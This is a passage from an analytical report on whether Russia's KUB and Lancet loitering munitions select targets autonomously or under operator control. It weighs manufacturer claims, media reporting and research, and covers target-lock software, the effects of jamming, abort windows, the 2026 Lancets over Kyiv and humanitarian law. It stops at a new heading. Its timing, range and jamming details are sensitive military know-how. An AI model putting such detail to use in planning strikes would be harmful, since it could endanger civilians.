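Most claims about the use of the KUB and the Lancet in Syria come from Russian state media or the manufacturer. The evidence is better for the Lancet. The National Interest's *Drones Hunting Drones* (2021) refers to Russian videos of special forces testing small loitering munitions in combat there in 2019 and 2020, and Army Recognition's *Lancet-1* dates the weapon's first combat use to November 2020. In April 2021 the state news agency TASS reported that a "kamikaze drone" had destroyed a machine-gun position and a pickup carrying commanders of the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. Army Recognition's *Russia armed forces have tested in Syria serial production of kamikaze drones* reports a Russian commentator's later claim that dozens of Lancet-3s had destroyed buildings and vehicles in Syria. None of these accounts includes independent evidence of who was in the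 pickup. Gregory Allen's May 2022 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, says the Lancets in Syria flew under remote control.

Army Recognition says the KUB was first used in Syria in 2015, four years before the Abu Dhabi fair. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) mentions similar reports of tests between 2015 and 2018, citing a weapons database and an aviation website. An early prototype may have been tested then, but there is nothing to check the date against. In December 2021, Russian state agencies claimed that KUBs had struck militants in Idlib province. Kalashnikov, which had just received permission to export the weapon, then advertised its "successful experience of combat use".

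If Russian troops did attack people with the KUB before November 2021, when it passed its state tests, they used a weapon that had not finished its official trials. Earlier that year, in a text carried by Army Recognition (2021), TASS still expected such weapons to reach the armed forces "in the near future". Russia could argue that combat was part of the testing, though the Russian text of its UN papers mentions only realistic conditions.

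### An ordinary Lancet attack

Russian troops seldom used the Lancet in the first months of the full-scale invasion and used it in large numbers only from October 2022. They usually aimed it at artillery, air defences, radars and command posts.

An attack often begins when the crew of an Orlan-10, an uncrewed reconnaissance plane, spots a target such as a howitzer and passes on its position. Soldiers then launch the Lancet from a catapult, and it cruises towards the area at 80 to 110 km/h. According to the Ukrainian newspaper Kyiv Post, the Orlan can also carry a radio repeater that lets the operator control the Lancet from further away. Sometimes the operator scouts with the Lancet itself, which saves the time needed to launch a second drone.

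A Lancet takes about 20 minutes to fly from its catapult to a howitzer 30 km away. In that time the howitzer's crew may have towed it off, or villagers may have walked up to it. The most important moment for human control is therefore the operator's second look, through the Lancet's own camera. The operator has to find the object the Orlan crew reported, decide whether it is still a proper target and, if so, steer the Lancet into a dive. The dive reaches about 300 km/h, so the last kilometre takes 12 seconds.

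In principle, the operator can call off the attack as long as he is receiving video and the Lancet has room to turn away. There is no known figure for how late he can do this. For comparison, the Israeli firm Elbit says that operators of its SkyStriker can abort up to two seconds before impact, and a diving Lancet covers about 170 metres in two seconds. Because the operator also needs time to notice a change and react, his last real chance probably comes several seconds before impact. The scene can still change in those seconds, as in some published videos where soldiers hear or see the Lancet coming and run.

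Kyiv Post also reports that the operator of a Lancet-3 caught in a protective net can still set off its warhead. If so, the operator's link to the munition sometimes survives the impact. But he may be unable to prevent an explosion after an ordinary hit, since the warhead may go off by itself.

The operator's last chance comes much earlier if jamming cuts the link. Kyiv Post reported that Ukrainian jammers disabled Lancets this way, which is good evidence that the ordinary Lancet of the period needed its operator. Kalashnikov had advertised it from the start as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target", but a weapon that could do this reliably would have kept going after losing its signal. The function may not have worked, or Russian troops may have left it off. Kalashnikov may also have meant less than it seemed to, because ZALA's chief designer, Alexander Zakharov, spoke of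 a weapon that independently finds "the assigned target", which implies that a person has assigned one. In mid to late 2023, Russia added software that follows a chosen target, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

### Sending a KUB to coordinates

The KUB could work more like a small cruise missile. An operator enters a target's coordinates, and the autopilot flies the weapon there by satellite navigation. Zakharov has said that the KUB can also take target information from the army's tactical control system, so whoever finds the target may be far from whoever launches the weapon.

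A human chooses the target in this case too, but only as a location. If an ammunition truck drives off during the flight and a family car parks in the same spot, the KUB will hit the car. This is why sources describe it as suitable only for static targets. Another drone's crew might be watching the spot, but it is not publicly known whether anyone could recall a KUB in flight.

Kalashnikov's announcement gave a second way of aiming the KUB, and much of the later dispute was about what it meant. In the English version, the target coordinates are "specified manually or acquired from payload targeting image". The second option could mean that the operator picks an object in the picture from the drone's camera, or that the operator loads a picture of a type of target, such as a tank, before launch and the KUB searches for a match. The first reading seems more likely because another version of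 the company's text refers to an image *from* the guidance payload, which holds the camera. But the sentence is too short to rule out the second.

### The dispute of March 2022

On 12 March 2022 Ukrainian officials said that a KUB with metal ball bearings in its warhead had come down on a tall building in Podil, a historic district in central Kyiv, and set the roof on fire. Over the following days people posted photographs of KUBs that had crashed without exploding. *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots* (Kahn, 2022) describes one lying belly-up on a Kyiv street with its nose crushed.

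On 15 March, the American analyst Zachary Kallenborn argued in *Russia may have used a killer robot in Ukraine. Now what?* (2022) that Russia might have used a weapon that picks its own targets. He wrote that the KUB, given an uploaded image, was capable of "real-time recognition and classification of detected objects". He took this from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, which had helped to prepare Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022), a survey of ten weapons. WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022) brought the story to a wider public. It warned that it was unclear whether the drone had worked in this way in Ukraine, but Allen complains that other outlets dropped the warning.

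Allen traced the claim to an August 2019 press release about a ZALA product called Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification. He found no mention in it of the KUB or any military use, and says ZALA was selling the product to industry and agriculture. Bode and Watts also found no mention of the KUB in the release. The claim became stronger as others repeated it. PAX wrote of "detected objects", which could include cattle on a farm, but the trade site Army Technology later wrote of "targets" when describing the KUB. Army Recognition's *Russian forces in Ukraine use drone with Artificial Intelligence technology* stated as fact that drones in Ukraine could identify Western military equipment, and cited ZALA's 2019 announcement as its source.

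Allen's other arguments are weaker. He points out that a Rostec executive compared the KUB to the Israeli Orbiter 1K, whose operator selects targets on a video feed. But early press reports said the Orbiter 1K could also find and destroy a target independently, so the comparison is weak evidence that the KUB relied on an operator. He also thinks Kalashnikov would have boasted if the KUB could select its own targets. That is plausible, since the company talked openly about wanting fully automated weapons, though it might keep quiet about a wartime upgrade. His best technical point is that recognition software needs many pictures of enemy equipment taken under similar conditions, which Russia had little chance to collect before the invasion.

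Photographs of the wreckage identified the model and its fragmentation warhead, which were never in dispute, but did not settle the matter. No one published the software or mission data from a KUB's memory, which might have shown how it had navigated to Kyiv. It was also unclear whether the drones had malfunctioned or Ukrainian forces had brought them down. They may have been heading elsewhere when they crashed, so the crash sites were weak evidence of their intended targets.

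Footage does not show how the KUB's targets were chosen either. In May 2022 the Russian Defence Ministry released a video of a KUB hitting an American-made M777 howitzer, but a strike on a stationary gun looks the same on film whether someone typed in its coordinates or software recognised its barrel. On the public evidence, the KUB in Kyiv is unlikely to have chosen its own target. The main reason for doubt is that the claim that it could rested on a press release about something else.

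### The Bode and Watts catalogue

Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London, tried to answer the question for loitering munitions in general. Their 2023 catalogue covers 24 of them, including the KUB and the Lancet-3. They used material from manufacturers and defence ministries where they could, then trade press, other catalogues and social media. A Russian speaker helped with the Russian entries.

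Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* codes the weapons in words, without scores. Each entry has three headings on autonomy, covering attack (tracking moving targets, recognising objects), human control over targeting (approving a target, aborting a strike) and flight. An entry can include conflicting claims. The one for the Israeli Harop includes analysts who say that it can attack with no human intervention, along with its maker's statement that an operator selects the target on video.

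All 24 weapons appeared to have some autonomous navigation. Manufacturers advertised most of them as having a human "in the loop", and a majority had some means of aborting a strike. At least eight, including the KUB, came with a claim of target or object recognition. The study later concludes that it is unclear whether the KUB uses AI for targeting at all, which is compatible with that claim only because the catalogue records how people describe a weapon. For the Lancet-3, the study found references to AI and to finding targets without guidance, and also a function that lets an operator inspect the target before the strike.

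Bode and Watts concluded that the KUB and the Lancet both appeared to operate with a human in the loop, but that many of the munitions in Ukraine might have a "latent" ability to attack without one. They say they cannot know whether anyone uses it. Their caution is sensible, but a latent ability inferred from advertising is very hard to disprove.

Their larger argument is that even an operator who still makes the decision may accept whatever the machine suggests when he must approve a target within seconds, under fire, especially if he has had little training and does not understand the software. They base this partly on their earlier research on air defence, including the American Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Longer range and flight time also make it less certain where and when a strike will happen. In their view, human control can become "more nominal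 than meaningful" without anyone formally giving it up.

The argument fits the two Russian weapons unevenly. Lancet operators in this period had no known software to suggest targets, so they had no machine to trust too much, though they might trust the Orlan crew too much. They could also work many kilometres from the front, unlike an infantryman with a small tube-launched drone. But they were still short of time, and it was hard to judge a scene through a small camera. In July 2022 the state agency RIA Novosti reported that Lancets were striking Ukrainian troops hiding in houses. An operator would find it hard to tell from above whether everyone inside was a soldier. For a KUB sent to coordinates, a summary by the University of Southern Denmark describes the problem better: operators may not always be able to verify a target visually before the attack.

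Bode and Watts infer reduced control from weapon descriptions and from research on other systems. They do not measure it, and they had no access to crews or training records. They also want a binding treaty and published the report with the campaign group Article 36. A defender of the Lancet could fairly answer that an operator with a camera has more control than a gunner firing an ordinary shell, who does not see the target and cannot stop the shell.

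### Would the exception for ordnance cover them?

Russia's definition of LAWS excludes ordnance, and both the KUB and the Lancet look like ordnance, since each flies once and explodes. Russian news agencies call them loitering munitions. But the KUB's manufacturer calls it the KUB-BLA, and BLA is the Russian abbreviation for an unmanned aerial vehicle. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering munitions*, also define the whole class as "expendable uncrewed aircraft". Russia could argue under either label that the weapons are not LAWS, because it has also opposed treating unmanned aircraft as LAWS.

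The exception makes no difference for Russia's normal use of these weapons up to mid-2023. An operator steered the Lancet and someone entered the KUB's coordinates, so neither weapon operated without any involvement of an operator. The exception would matter only for a KUB that searched by itself for anything resembling a stored picture.

### The four questions

The conclusions about the Lancet are fairly well supported, because the maker's statements, the strike videos and Ukrainian reporting all indicate that an operator guided it. Those about the KUB depend mostly on Kalashnikov's description and assume that soldiers gave it coordinates.

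| Question | Lancet | KUB sent to coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | Usually a reconnaissance crew found it and the operator confirmed it on video | Whoever supplied the coordinates, which fix a place and not an object |
| Who could still stop the attack? | The operator, until the link failed or the last seconds of the dive | Unknown after launch |
| What limits applied? | About 40 minutes of flight; no published limits on target type | One point on the map, within 40 km and half an hour of flight |
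| Who ordered the weapon's use? | Not public | Not public |

Russia's UN papers assign responsibility to the official who ordered the mission, and this matters even when an operator is in full control. Suppose an Orlan crew mistakes a farm vehicle for a rocket launcher and the Lancet operator, with seconds to look, agrees. The official would be responsible under the papers, although the operator was the last person who could have prevented the strike.

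## Automatic target lock and recognition on the Lancet, late 2023 to 2026

Until mid-2023 a Lancet operator had to keep steering until impact, and was most likely to lose the link in the last few seconds. As the drone dives, hills, trees and buildings come between it and a distant antenna. It also gets closer to the people at the target, who have the most reason to jam it. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so a jammer's signal from 300 m away is 10,000 times stronger at the drone than the signal from an equally powerful transmitter 30 km away.

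A jammer near the target mainly drowns out the commands sent to the drone. The drone's video may last longer because its receiver is far from the jammer. An operator can therefore still see the attack clearly after losing the ability to stop it.

A drone without target lock that loses its commands continues on its last course or crashes. If the link fails five seconds before impact, a truck driving at 36 km/h will have moved 50 m by the time the Lancet arrives. Target lock corrects for this because the tracking software runs on board and keeps steering the drone with or without a link. Janes describes Ukrainian drones that work in much the same way.

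A simple lock can track a target's shape and contrast without being able to identify the target, so footage of a lock is not evidence of target recognition, let alone autonomous target selection.

### The first locks, October 2023

The earliest widely discussed footage of a lock shows a Lancet attacking what appears to be an RM-70 rocket launcher on 18 October 2023, about 9 km from the front line near Toretsk. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone*, the operator keeps the launcher inside a large square. A green border then closes around it, the message "target acquired" appears, and the crosshair stays on the launcher until impact. In other accounts the message is "target locked", probably a different translation.

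Russian Telegram channels credited the strike to a new model, the Izdeliye-53 ("product 53"). According to Defence Blog, the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express thought the weapon was more likely an ordinary Lancet, because it had two X-shaped wings of equal length. If so, ZALA had probably added the lock through a software update to a weapon it was already mass-producing. Defense Express also judged that the software helped the operator aim but did not replace him.

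EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia's Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* presented the same strike, along with one on a DANA howitzer, as automatic identification and destruction. But the operator had framed the launcher before the software locked on. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* also points out that a viewer can't tell from video alone whether the software was guiding the drone in its dive or only highlighting the target for the operator.

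Some claims of autonomy predate the evidence for it. The OECD's *Russian AI-Enabled Lancet Drone Causes Destruction in Ukraine Conflict*, an AI-generated incident note, treats autonomous attack by the Lancet-3 as an established fact. The note is dated 30 May 2023, more than four months before the RM-70 strike.

### Claims about the Izdeliye-53

The claims about the Izdeliye-53 began as promotion. Charter97 (2023), a Belarusian opposition outlet, reports that Aeroscan, a Russian commercial drone operator, presented the model in August 2023 and said it could identify targets on its own using preset parameters. The state television channel Rossiya 24 showed the new Lancet in flight.

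In late October the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, cited Russian sources as saying that troops had started using the Izdeliye-53 on 21 October and that it had an automatic system for distinguishing types of target. ISW added that Russia was not yet using it widely and was testing it for synchronised mass attacks.

News sites repeated this under much firmer headlines. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian army using new drone that autonomously identifies targets, ISW* kept "supposedly" in its text, and Ivashkiv (2023), in *Russian forces use new drone that autonomously identifies targets*, kept "reportedly". ISW was repeating Russian sources, who may well have been repeating Aeroscan, but anyone who read only the headlines would think ISW had confirmed that the drone could identify targets autonomously. Army Recognition's *Russia Introduces Izdeliye-53 Z-53 Kamikaze Drone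 with Automatic Guidance System* also relies on Russian sources, so it adds no independent support.

If Aeroscan's description was accurate, the Izdeliye-53 could have come close to autonomous target selection. A person would have set the type of target before launch, and the drone might then have chosen which object of that type to attack. But "identify" may instead mean that the drone marks objects for an operator to approve, and a test of group attacks does not show that the drones could work as a swarm.

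### Misses and vehicle names, early 2024

A video from late January 2024 also shows the lock failing. A Lancet-3 locks on to an armoured vehicle, then swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. During a dive, the vehicle grows quickly in the picture and the view shifts from its side to its roof, so a tracker that follows shape and contrast can switch to something nearby that better matches the previous image. Russia lost a drone in this case, but there could as easily have been a house beside the vehicle.

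The journalist David Hambling wrote in Forbes on 14 February that neither the lock message nor the box around the target had appeared in Lancet videos for about two weeks. He concluded that Russia had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Breaking Defense found three specialists who thought this probable: Stacie Pettyjohn of CNAS, Samuel Bendett, and Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory. Kott added that he had seen no independent confirmation and doubted that any could exist.

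If Russia did withdraw the software, it brought back some version within weeks. On 1 March, Forbes' *Russian Kamikaze Drone Now Seems To Identify Its Own Targets* (2024) described a smarter lock with automated object identification, which displayed vehicle names instead of a general message. SOFX's *Russia's Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024), a summary of this reporting, mentions the 2S1 Gvozdika howitzer and the Leopard 2 tank. A few weeks is a short time to recall and repair software, so ZALA may just have been replacing one version with the next.

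The names on the screen are fairly good evidence of recognition, since a tracker that only follows contrast could not produce them. Recognition would also make the lock more reliable, because the software could check that each new image still contains a howitzer rather than rubble. But viewers cannot tell from a name who picked the vehicle, and SOFX reports that scout drones still found the target first. Nobody has published an error rate for the names. Russian editors choose which clips to release, so the public would seldom see mistakes, such as a tractor labelled as a tank.

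### Does the Lancet hunt alone?

Most English-language accounts of the lock's failures go back to Hambling. DroneXL's *The Promising Yet Flawed Journey of the Lancet Drone* summarises his February article, and Breaking Defense asked specialists about it. The Institute for the Study of War's June 2025 report cites the article for the glitches, the debris strike and Western doubts about how automated the Lancet was. ISW also links to the debris footage, so others can check that case. On the other points, several publications agree because they all rely on Hambling's careful viewing of videos.

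Some of the evidence that the Lancet needed a human operator is independent of him. Pettyjohn had written before his article appeared that the Lancet-3's advertised autonomous engagement was unverified. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, which keeps a database of foreign parts in Russian weapons, wrote that the drone can follow a target in the air and attacks after a command from the operator (NACP, 2024).

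ISW concluded in June 2025 that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets on their own and still relied on people, and that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. The same report did relay claims that a different Russian drone, then flying in small test groups, selected targets and struck them without an operator's approval. ISW's finding on machine vision is now more than a year old, and Russia has kept updating the Lancet.

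ISW also reports that Russian developers worked on fibre-optic drones in parallel, probably to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. Both technologies counter jamming, but an operator keeps steering a fibre-optic drone during its dive, while machine vision lets a drone continue the dive without human control.

### The Lancets sent to Kyiv

On the morning of 16 March 2026, wreckage of a Russian drone landed about a metre from the Independence Monument in central Kyiv, hurting nobody. Radio Svoboda's *«Ланцет» із ШІ чи спецоперація* (2026) reports that Defense Express identified it as a Lancet and thought it very likely that AI had let it navigate, find targets and strike without a link to an operator. Defense Express relied mainly on coloured circles on the wings, which resembled markings on the V2U, a more autonomous Russian drone.

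The square is more than 200 km from the nearest Russian territory, but the Lancet's usual range is about 50 km. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advised Ukraine's defence minister, at first insisted the flight was impossible. In Interfax-Ukraine's *No Lancets can reach Kyiv* (2026), he suggested that larger Shahed drones had dropped the debris on purpose.

He changed his account the next day. UNN's *Russia launched an information operation and deployed 40 "Lancets" on Kyiv* reports that he now believed Russia had fitted 40 Lancets with extra batteries in place of their warheads, waited for a favourable wind and launched them from the closest point to Kyiv. Ukrainian forces shot down most of them. He thought the purpose was publicity, perhaps to help the manufacturer win new orders. ArmyInform's *Russian-style showmanship* (2026), on the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's news site, carried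 the same account.

The number is doubtful. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for March 16-20, 2026* (2026) notes that a pro-Russian project counts slightly more than 100 Lancets a month along the whole front, and its analysts thought it unlikely that Russia would use a third of them in a day for such an unclear goal. GUR later confirmed that the debris on the square came from a Lancet, according to UNN's *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack*, but this does not establish how many were launched.

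Whether an operator could have stayed in contact at that distance depends partly on the height of the drone and the antenna. Markic (2026) explains in *Ukraine, the case of the LANCET loitering munition over Kyiv* that the 50 km figure is the radius of radio control, and that the drone itself can fly further. Drone radio mostly needs a clear line between the antennas, so the curve of the earth limits its range. By a standard rule of thumb, a drone at an altitude of 1.5 km stays in view of an antenna near the ground out to about 160 km, or about 200 km if the antenna stands 100 m up on a hill or mast. If the drone flies at 100 m, the range from an antenna near the ground drops to about 40 km.

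This fits Beskrestnov's view that Russia could have controlled the Lancets by radio at an altitude of 1.5 km but could not have used them to attack ground targets. They would have lost radio contact as they descended. A launch from Belarus, about 90 km from Kyiv, would have helped, but an operator with a low antenna would still have lost contact with the drone somewhere below an altitude of 500 m.

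Other aircraft could have relayed the signal. According to Interfax-Ukraine, Defense Express did not rule out mobile networks or mesh modems, radios that let each drone relay the others' signals. Markic suggested that Shaheds might have carried the Lancets most of the way. Later that year, Russia seems to have controlled other drones live over Kyiv. According to NV's *SBU drone strike was guided locally, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov thought an operator had probably used a nearby relay to guide the drone that struck the headquarters of Ukraine's security service on 4 September. Moroziuk's *'Very difficult to defeat'* (2026) describes Russia's use of mesh networks in long-range drones over Kyiv. But neither report shows that the Lancets had such a link in March.

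Hambling thinks the drones might have had no link at all. In the analysis relayed by UNIAN's *"Ланцет" на Майдані* (2026), he notes that the circles were on the underside of the wings, where other drones would not see them. He thinks the circles let Russia work out from social media photographs which drone had arrived. Two circles in different colours would give enough combinations for 40 drones, and planners who could not receive a signal from the drones would need some such method. His explanation of the circles is more convincing than the swarm theory, but it does not explain how the drones navigated. He suggests they may have matched the ground below against stored images.

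Either way, the flight is weak evidence of how Lancets select targets. If Beskrestnov is right about the batteries, these Lancets had no warheads, and whoever planned the flight had already chosen Kyiv.

GUR published its wider findings on 23 March. According to ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026), an operator guides the Lancet in real time, while Russia is trying to add elements of autonomous targeting with AI modules based on the Nvidia Jetson, a small computer. GUR's statement that an operator still guides the weapon is quite credible, because GUR openly wanted the publication to strengthen sanctions, and claiming that the Lancet already found and attacked targets without an operator would have served that aim better. But the statement applies to the Lancet in general, and GUR did not explain how anyone guided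 the ones over Kyiv.

According to DroneXL, Hambling's February 2024 article had already linked the lock to a Jetson module, so the computer was not a new discovery. GUR's word "attempting" is cautious, because lock messages had appeared in videos more than two years earlier. Euromaidan Press' *GUR* is clearer, reporting that visual lock is already in use while fully autonomous weapons remain out of reach.

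### ZALA's description in 2026

ZALA also says that an operator confirms the target. In April 2026 Lenta.ru carried a statement from the company on how the Lancet works under jamming. The statement describes IRRA, a system that detects, identifies and follows targets automatically. ZALA says IRRA can take "key decisions" at the moment of attack, but adds that the guidance acts on the operator's confirmed command.

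According to a June statement from ZALA, the system marks potential targets, the operator confirms one, and the software then locks on and follows it. If the link breaks, the munition can still finish the attack. Lenta.ru printed this sequence under a headline about attacks completed without human participation. State television's website used a similar headline, but the quotation in Balakirev's *Zala* omits the operator's confirmation. ZALA has an incentive to make the Lancet sound independent, so its mention of the confirmation is somewhat credible.

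The Defence Ministry described such an attack the same month. TV Zvezda's *«Ланцет» уничтожил вражеский броневик при помощи ИИ в Харьковской области* (2026) reports that an operator followed a speeding armoured vehicle and the automatic lock then completed the strike.

IRRA may also have changed the reconnaissance that precedes a Lancet attack. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Российские дроны становятся неуязвимы для противника* reports that the system's software, aboard ZALA's reconnaissance drones, processes camera and thermal images without the operator, who receives only pictures of the military equipment it has detected. The Lancet then homes in "semi-automatically", according to the article.

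If the newspaper's description is accurate, Lancet crews now choose from what the software shows them, and Bode and Watts's warning about hurried approval applies much better than it did in the first years of the war. An operator might approve an armoured vehicle as a target without having seen the people walking past it. The operator can still check the target through the Lancet's own camera, if the link lasts that long and he doesn't simply trust the label.

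Russian crews try to maintain the link to the Lancet for as long as possible. An operator with the call sign "Kettle" told state media in August that a ZALA drone hovers above the target and relays the Lancet's signal until the Lancet has almost reached the ground (Mironov 2026, *В ВС РФ рассказали о связке дронов ZALA и "Ланцет"*). Such relays might explain another crew commander's claim, also carried by Lenta.ru, that Lancets had hit targets more than 130 km away. A new antenna seen in July may also strengthen the link, though according to the Telegram channel that Lenta.ru cites, it could equally be for satellite positioning.

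According to Lenta.ru's *Дроны ZALA ударят по цели без спутниковой навигации* (2026), ZALA's latest announcement, on 11 November, introduced Arsenal, an onboard AI platform meant to guide drones to their targets without satellite navigation, which can be jammed. A drone could use Arsenal to reach a place that a person had chosen, so the announcement is not evidence that the Lancet selects targets.

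### A truck, a lost link and a car

Suppose an operator locks a Lancet on to an army truck from 1 km away, 12 seconds before impact. After four seconds, a jammer cuts the link. Two seconds later, a family car pulls out from behind a house and stops beside the truck. The Lancet is still 500 m away, and an operator with a working link might have used the remaining six seconds to turn it aside.

If the lock holds, the Lancet hits the truck and the family is a few metres from the explosion. If the car passes in front of the truck, the lock may shift to the car, much as it shifted to the debris in January 2024. The Lancet would then hit a civilian vehicle that nobody chose, because of a tracking error and not because it was designed to select targets.

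The software may also lose the truck. It is not publicly known whether a Lancet then flies straight on, breaks off or looks for another vehicle of the same class. If it looks for another, it is selecting a target autonomously, even though a person chose the original one. Recognition would be of limited help, because civilian and military trucks can belong to the same class.

The operator can no longer intervene in time, which is one of the eight means of control on Russia's list. An "upper-level control system" could intervene instead only if it had its own working link, perhaps through a relay drone outside the jammer's range. The limits on time and area remain tight, at a few seconds and a few hundred metres. A limit on target types would protect the car only if the software could recognise it and break off the attack, and ZALA does not mention such a function in its descriptions of IRRA.

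The checks on design, production and testing may make a slipped lock less likely, but they cannot stop the dive. Training still affects the important decision of when to lock. An operator who waits until the last three seconds leaves little time for a car to appear, but gives the jammer more time to cut his link before he locks.

The lock has probably increased the number of dives that nobody can call off, because crews can now attack in places where jamming used to make attacks pointless. In this single attack, it may not have made the family any worse off. Without the lock, the operator would have lost control at the same moment, and an unguided Lancet might have hit the car anyway.

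Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. After the link fails, the car's arrival may not become apparent to anyone. If the video still works, the operator can see the car but can't cancel or suspend the attack.

### The four questions

In the best-documented Lancet attacks, a person chose or at least confirmed the target. Since IRRA was introduced, that person may have chosen from objects that software had already picked out. The Izdeliye-53 could be an exception, but the public evidence for that is mostly promotional material and reports based on it.

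The operator can stop the attack while the link works and the Lancet still has room to turn. After that, a locked Lancet can finish the attack and nobody can stop it.

A lock limits the Lancet to one object for the rest of the dive, as long as the tracking works. Russia has published no limits on the types of target or on how early an operator may lock on. The preset parameters that Aeroscan advertised for the Izdeliye-53 might have limited the type of target, but there is no public record of what they contained.

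The Defence Ministry attributed the June 2026 strike on the armoured vehicle to the 45th artillery brigade but did not name the officer who ordered it. Neither the unit that sent the Lancets to Kyiv nor the officer who ordered their use is publicly known.

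## Official statements about the operator, and operator-flown attacks on civilians

In most of the attacks described so far, an operator chose or at least confirmed the target. Russian rules may have required an operator, or the software may not have been good enough to work without one. Official statements could help show which explanation is right, but nearly all come from speeches and interviews. As far as outsiders know, Russia has published no order or field manual that requires an operator to approve each strike.

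### What ministers and commanders have said since 2021

In April 2021, Samuel Bendett said in Breaking Defense that the Defence Ministry's public statements pointed to a human "firmly in the loop to make the final strike decision". The ministry reasoned that a machine could not reproduce a soldier's experience and so should never be fully autonomous. It also worried that AI in nuclear warning systems might launch weapons based on the data alone, without an experienced officer to question it.

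Bendett also found official discussions that treated full autonomy as almost inevitable. Several projects aimed to build a robot that would travel to its target alone and then wait for approval. Two heavy drones in development, the Okhotnik and the Altius, were supposed to use onboard AI to select targets and even destroy them. The two positions are compatible if the ministry saw the human decision as a rule for the machines it had in 2021. Those machines needed an operator anyway, so the rule didn't limit how Russia could use them. In its statements, Russia doesn't say whether it would keep the rule if the software improved.

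On 21 May 2021, Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, announced that Russia had begun mass production of robots that could fight autonomously. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that he named none of them and that specialists debated which he meant. He may have meant less than it seemed, because the ministry's long-term plan was for ground vehicles to work without direct human participation against targets assigned to them. His announcement is closer to advertising than to doctrine, as is a proposal by the state arms group Rostec for an aerial "minefield" of Lancets that would fly at any intruder they detected.

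The nearest thing to doctrine is the ministry's 2022 Concept on weapons with AI, but officials have not since quoted any rule on strikes from it. In November 2025 Russia announced a new branch for drone warfare, the Unmanned Systems Forces. Its deputy head, Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, told reporters that the branch was assigning operators, engineers and technicians to its units, according to Kyiv Post. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia establishes Unmanned Systems Forces* (2025) reports that these units fight under a unified plan with the rest of the army. The branch evidently depends on human operators, but Ishtuganov did not explain who authorises a strike.

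Andrei Belousov, Shoigu's successor, told graduates of military academies on 23 June 2025 that there was a human being behind every algorithm and machine, according to TASS. This was advice to young officers about leadership, not a promise of human control, as he went on to speak about managing people, keeping discipline and taking responsibility for results. TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025) reports that he told the ministry's board on 17 December 2025 that deliveries of drones with "automatic target acquisition" and autonomous navigation had begun that year. He expected deliveries to grow exponentially in 2026.

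The defence minister's most specific remarks came on 29 June 2026, at a meeting with military correspondents. Anadolu's *Глава Минобороны РФ рассказал о внедрении ИИ в беспилотники* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two main uses of AI in drones were navigation and image recognition with automatic lock-on to targets. His word for the lock-on, автозахват, suggests locking on to an object more than searching for one, and "acquisition" in the TASS translation may stand for a similar expression. He did not say whether an operator had to choose the object first. ZALA has said more on this point about the Lancet than the minister has about Russian drones in general.

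Belousov also promised AI for air defence by November 2026. *Russian defense minister says Moscow developing AI system* (Teslova, 2026) describes the AI as helping with decisions, which implies that a person still makes them.

Belousov also claimed that the new drone troops were about three times as effective as others. Sputnik's *Russian Unmanned Systems Troops More Effective Than Conventional Units* (2026) translates the comparison group as "conventional units", but the Russian text refers to ordinary crews. The figure comes from the ministry's own data system, and Belousov did not define effectiveness. As an example of a mission, he described a drone force ordered to isolate an area and cut its supply routes. Such an order leaves the crews to choose which vehicles to attack. He did not explain how they should distinguish military from civilian vehicles on the same road.

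State media also published praise from commentators the same day. In Sputnik's *West Lags Behind Russia’s Next-Gen Model of Drone Warfare* (2026), one commentator called an AI system that tracks and destroys targets a breakthrough for the Geran, a long-range attack drone. These comments are promotional and do not show what orders the crews have.

In these remarks, Belousov neither withdrew nor repeated the position Bendett described in 2021. An unpublished order may still require an operator to approve every strike, but nobody outside the armed forces can check this, and a commander could change such an order without announcing it.

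### A link that jamming cannot cut

Even a strict rule on human control would help civilians only if operators used that control lawfully. Fibre-optic FPV drones are a good test of this because their operators can't use a lost link as an excuse.

A fiber-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable behind it as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera's picture as light, so radio jamming doesn't affect them, and the drone can drop behind a hill or a house without losing contact. The cable's length limits the drone's range, but the pilot can steer until impact unless the cable snaps.

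A jammer had cut the link to the Lancet in the earlier example, so its operator could not turn it away from the family car in the last six seconds. The pilot of a fibre-optic drone would still have had control during those seconds. At 100 km/h, a drone covers about 28 metres per second, so a pilot who notices a child when the drone is 100 metres away has roughly three and a half seconds to react. He can call off the attack until the drone is too close for him to react and turn it away.

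Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, calls these drones an example of the "timely intervention and deactivation" on Russia's list. He says they first struck the outskirts of Kharkiv in late February 2026. He also points out that operators have the same control when Russian forces use such drones to hunt civilians.

The first half of his argument is sound, but the second needs a qualification, because the main investigations of attacks on civilians did not look specifically at fibre-optic drones. Human Rights Watch studied quadcopters, small four-rotor drones that mostly dropped grenades and other munitions, and the UN's monitors counted short-range drones of all kinds. Their findings still apply to his argument, because a quadcopter releases its grenade on the operator's command. In those attacks, the operator's link to the drone was therefore working when they could have chosen not to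 release the grenade.

### The investigations in Kherson

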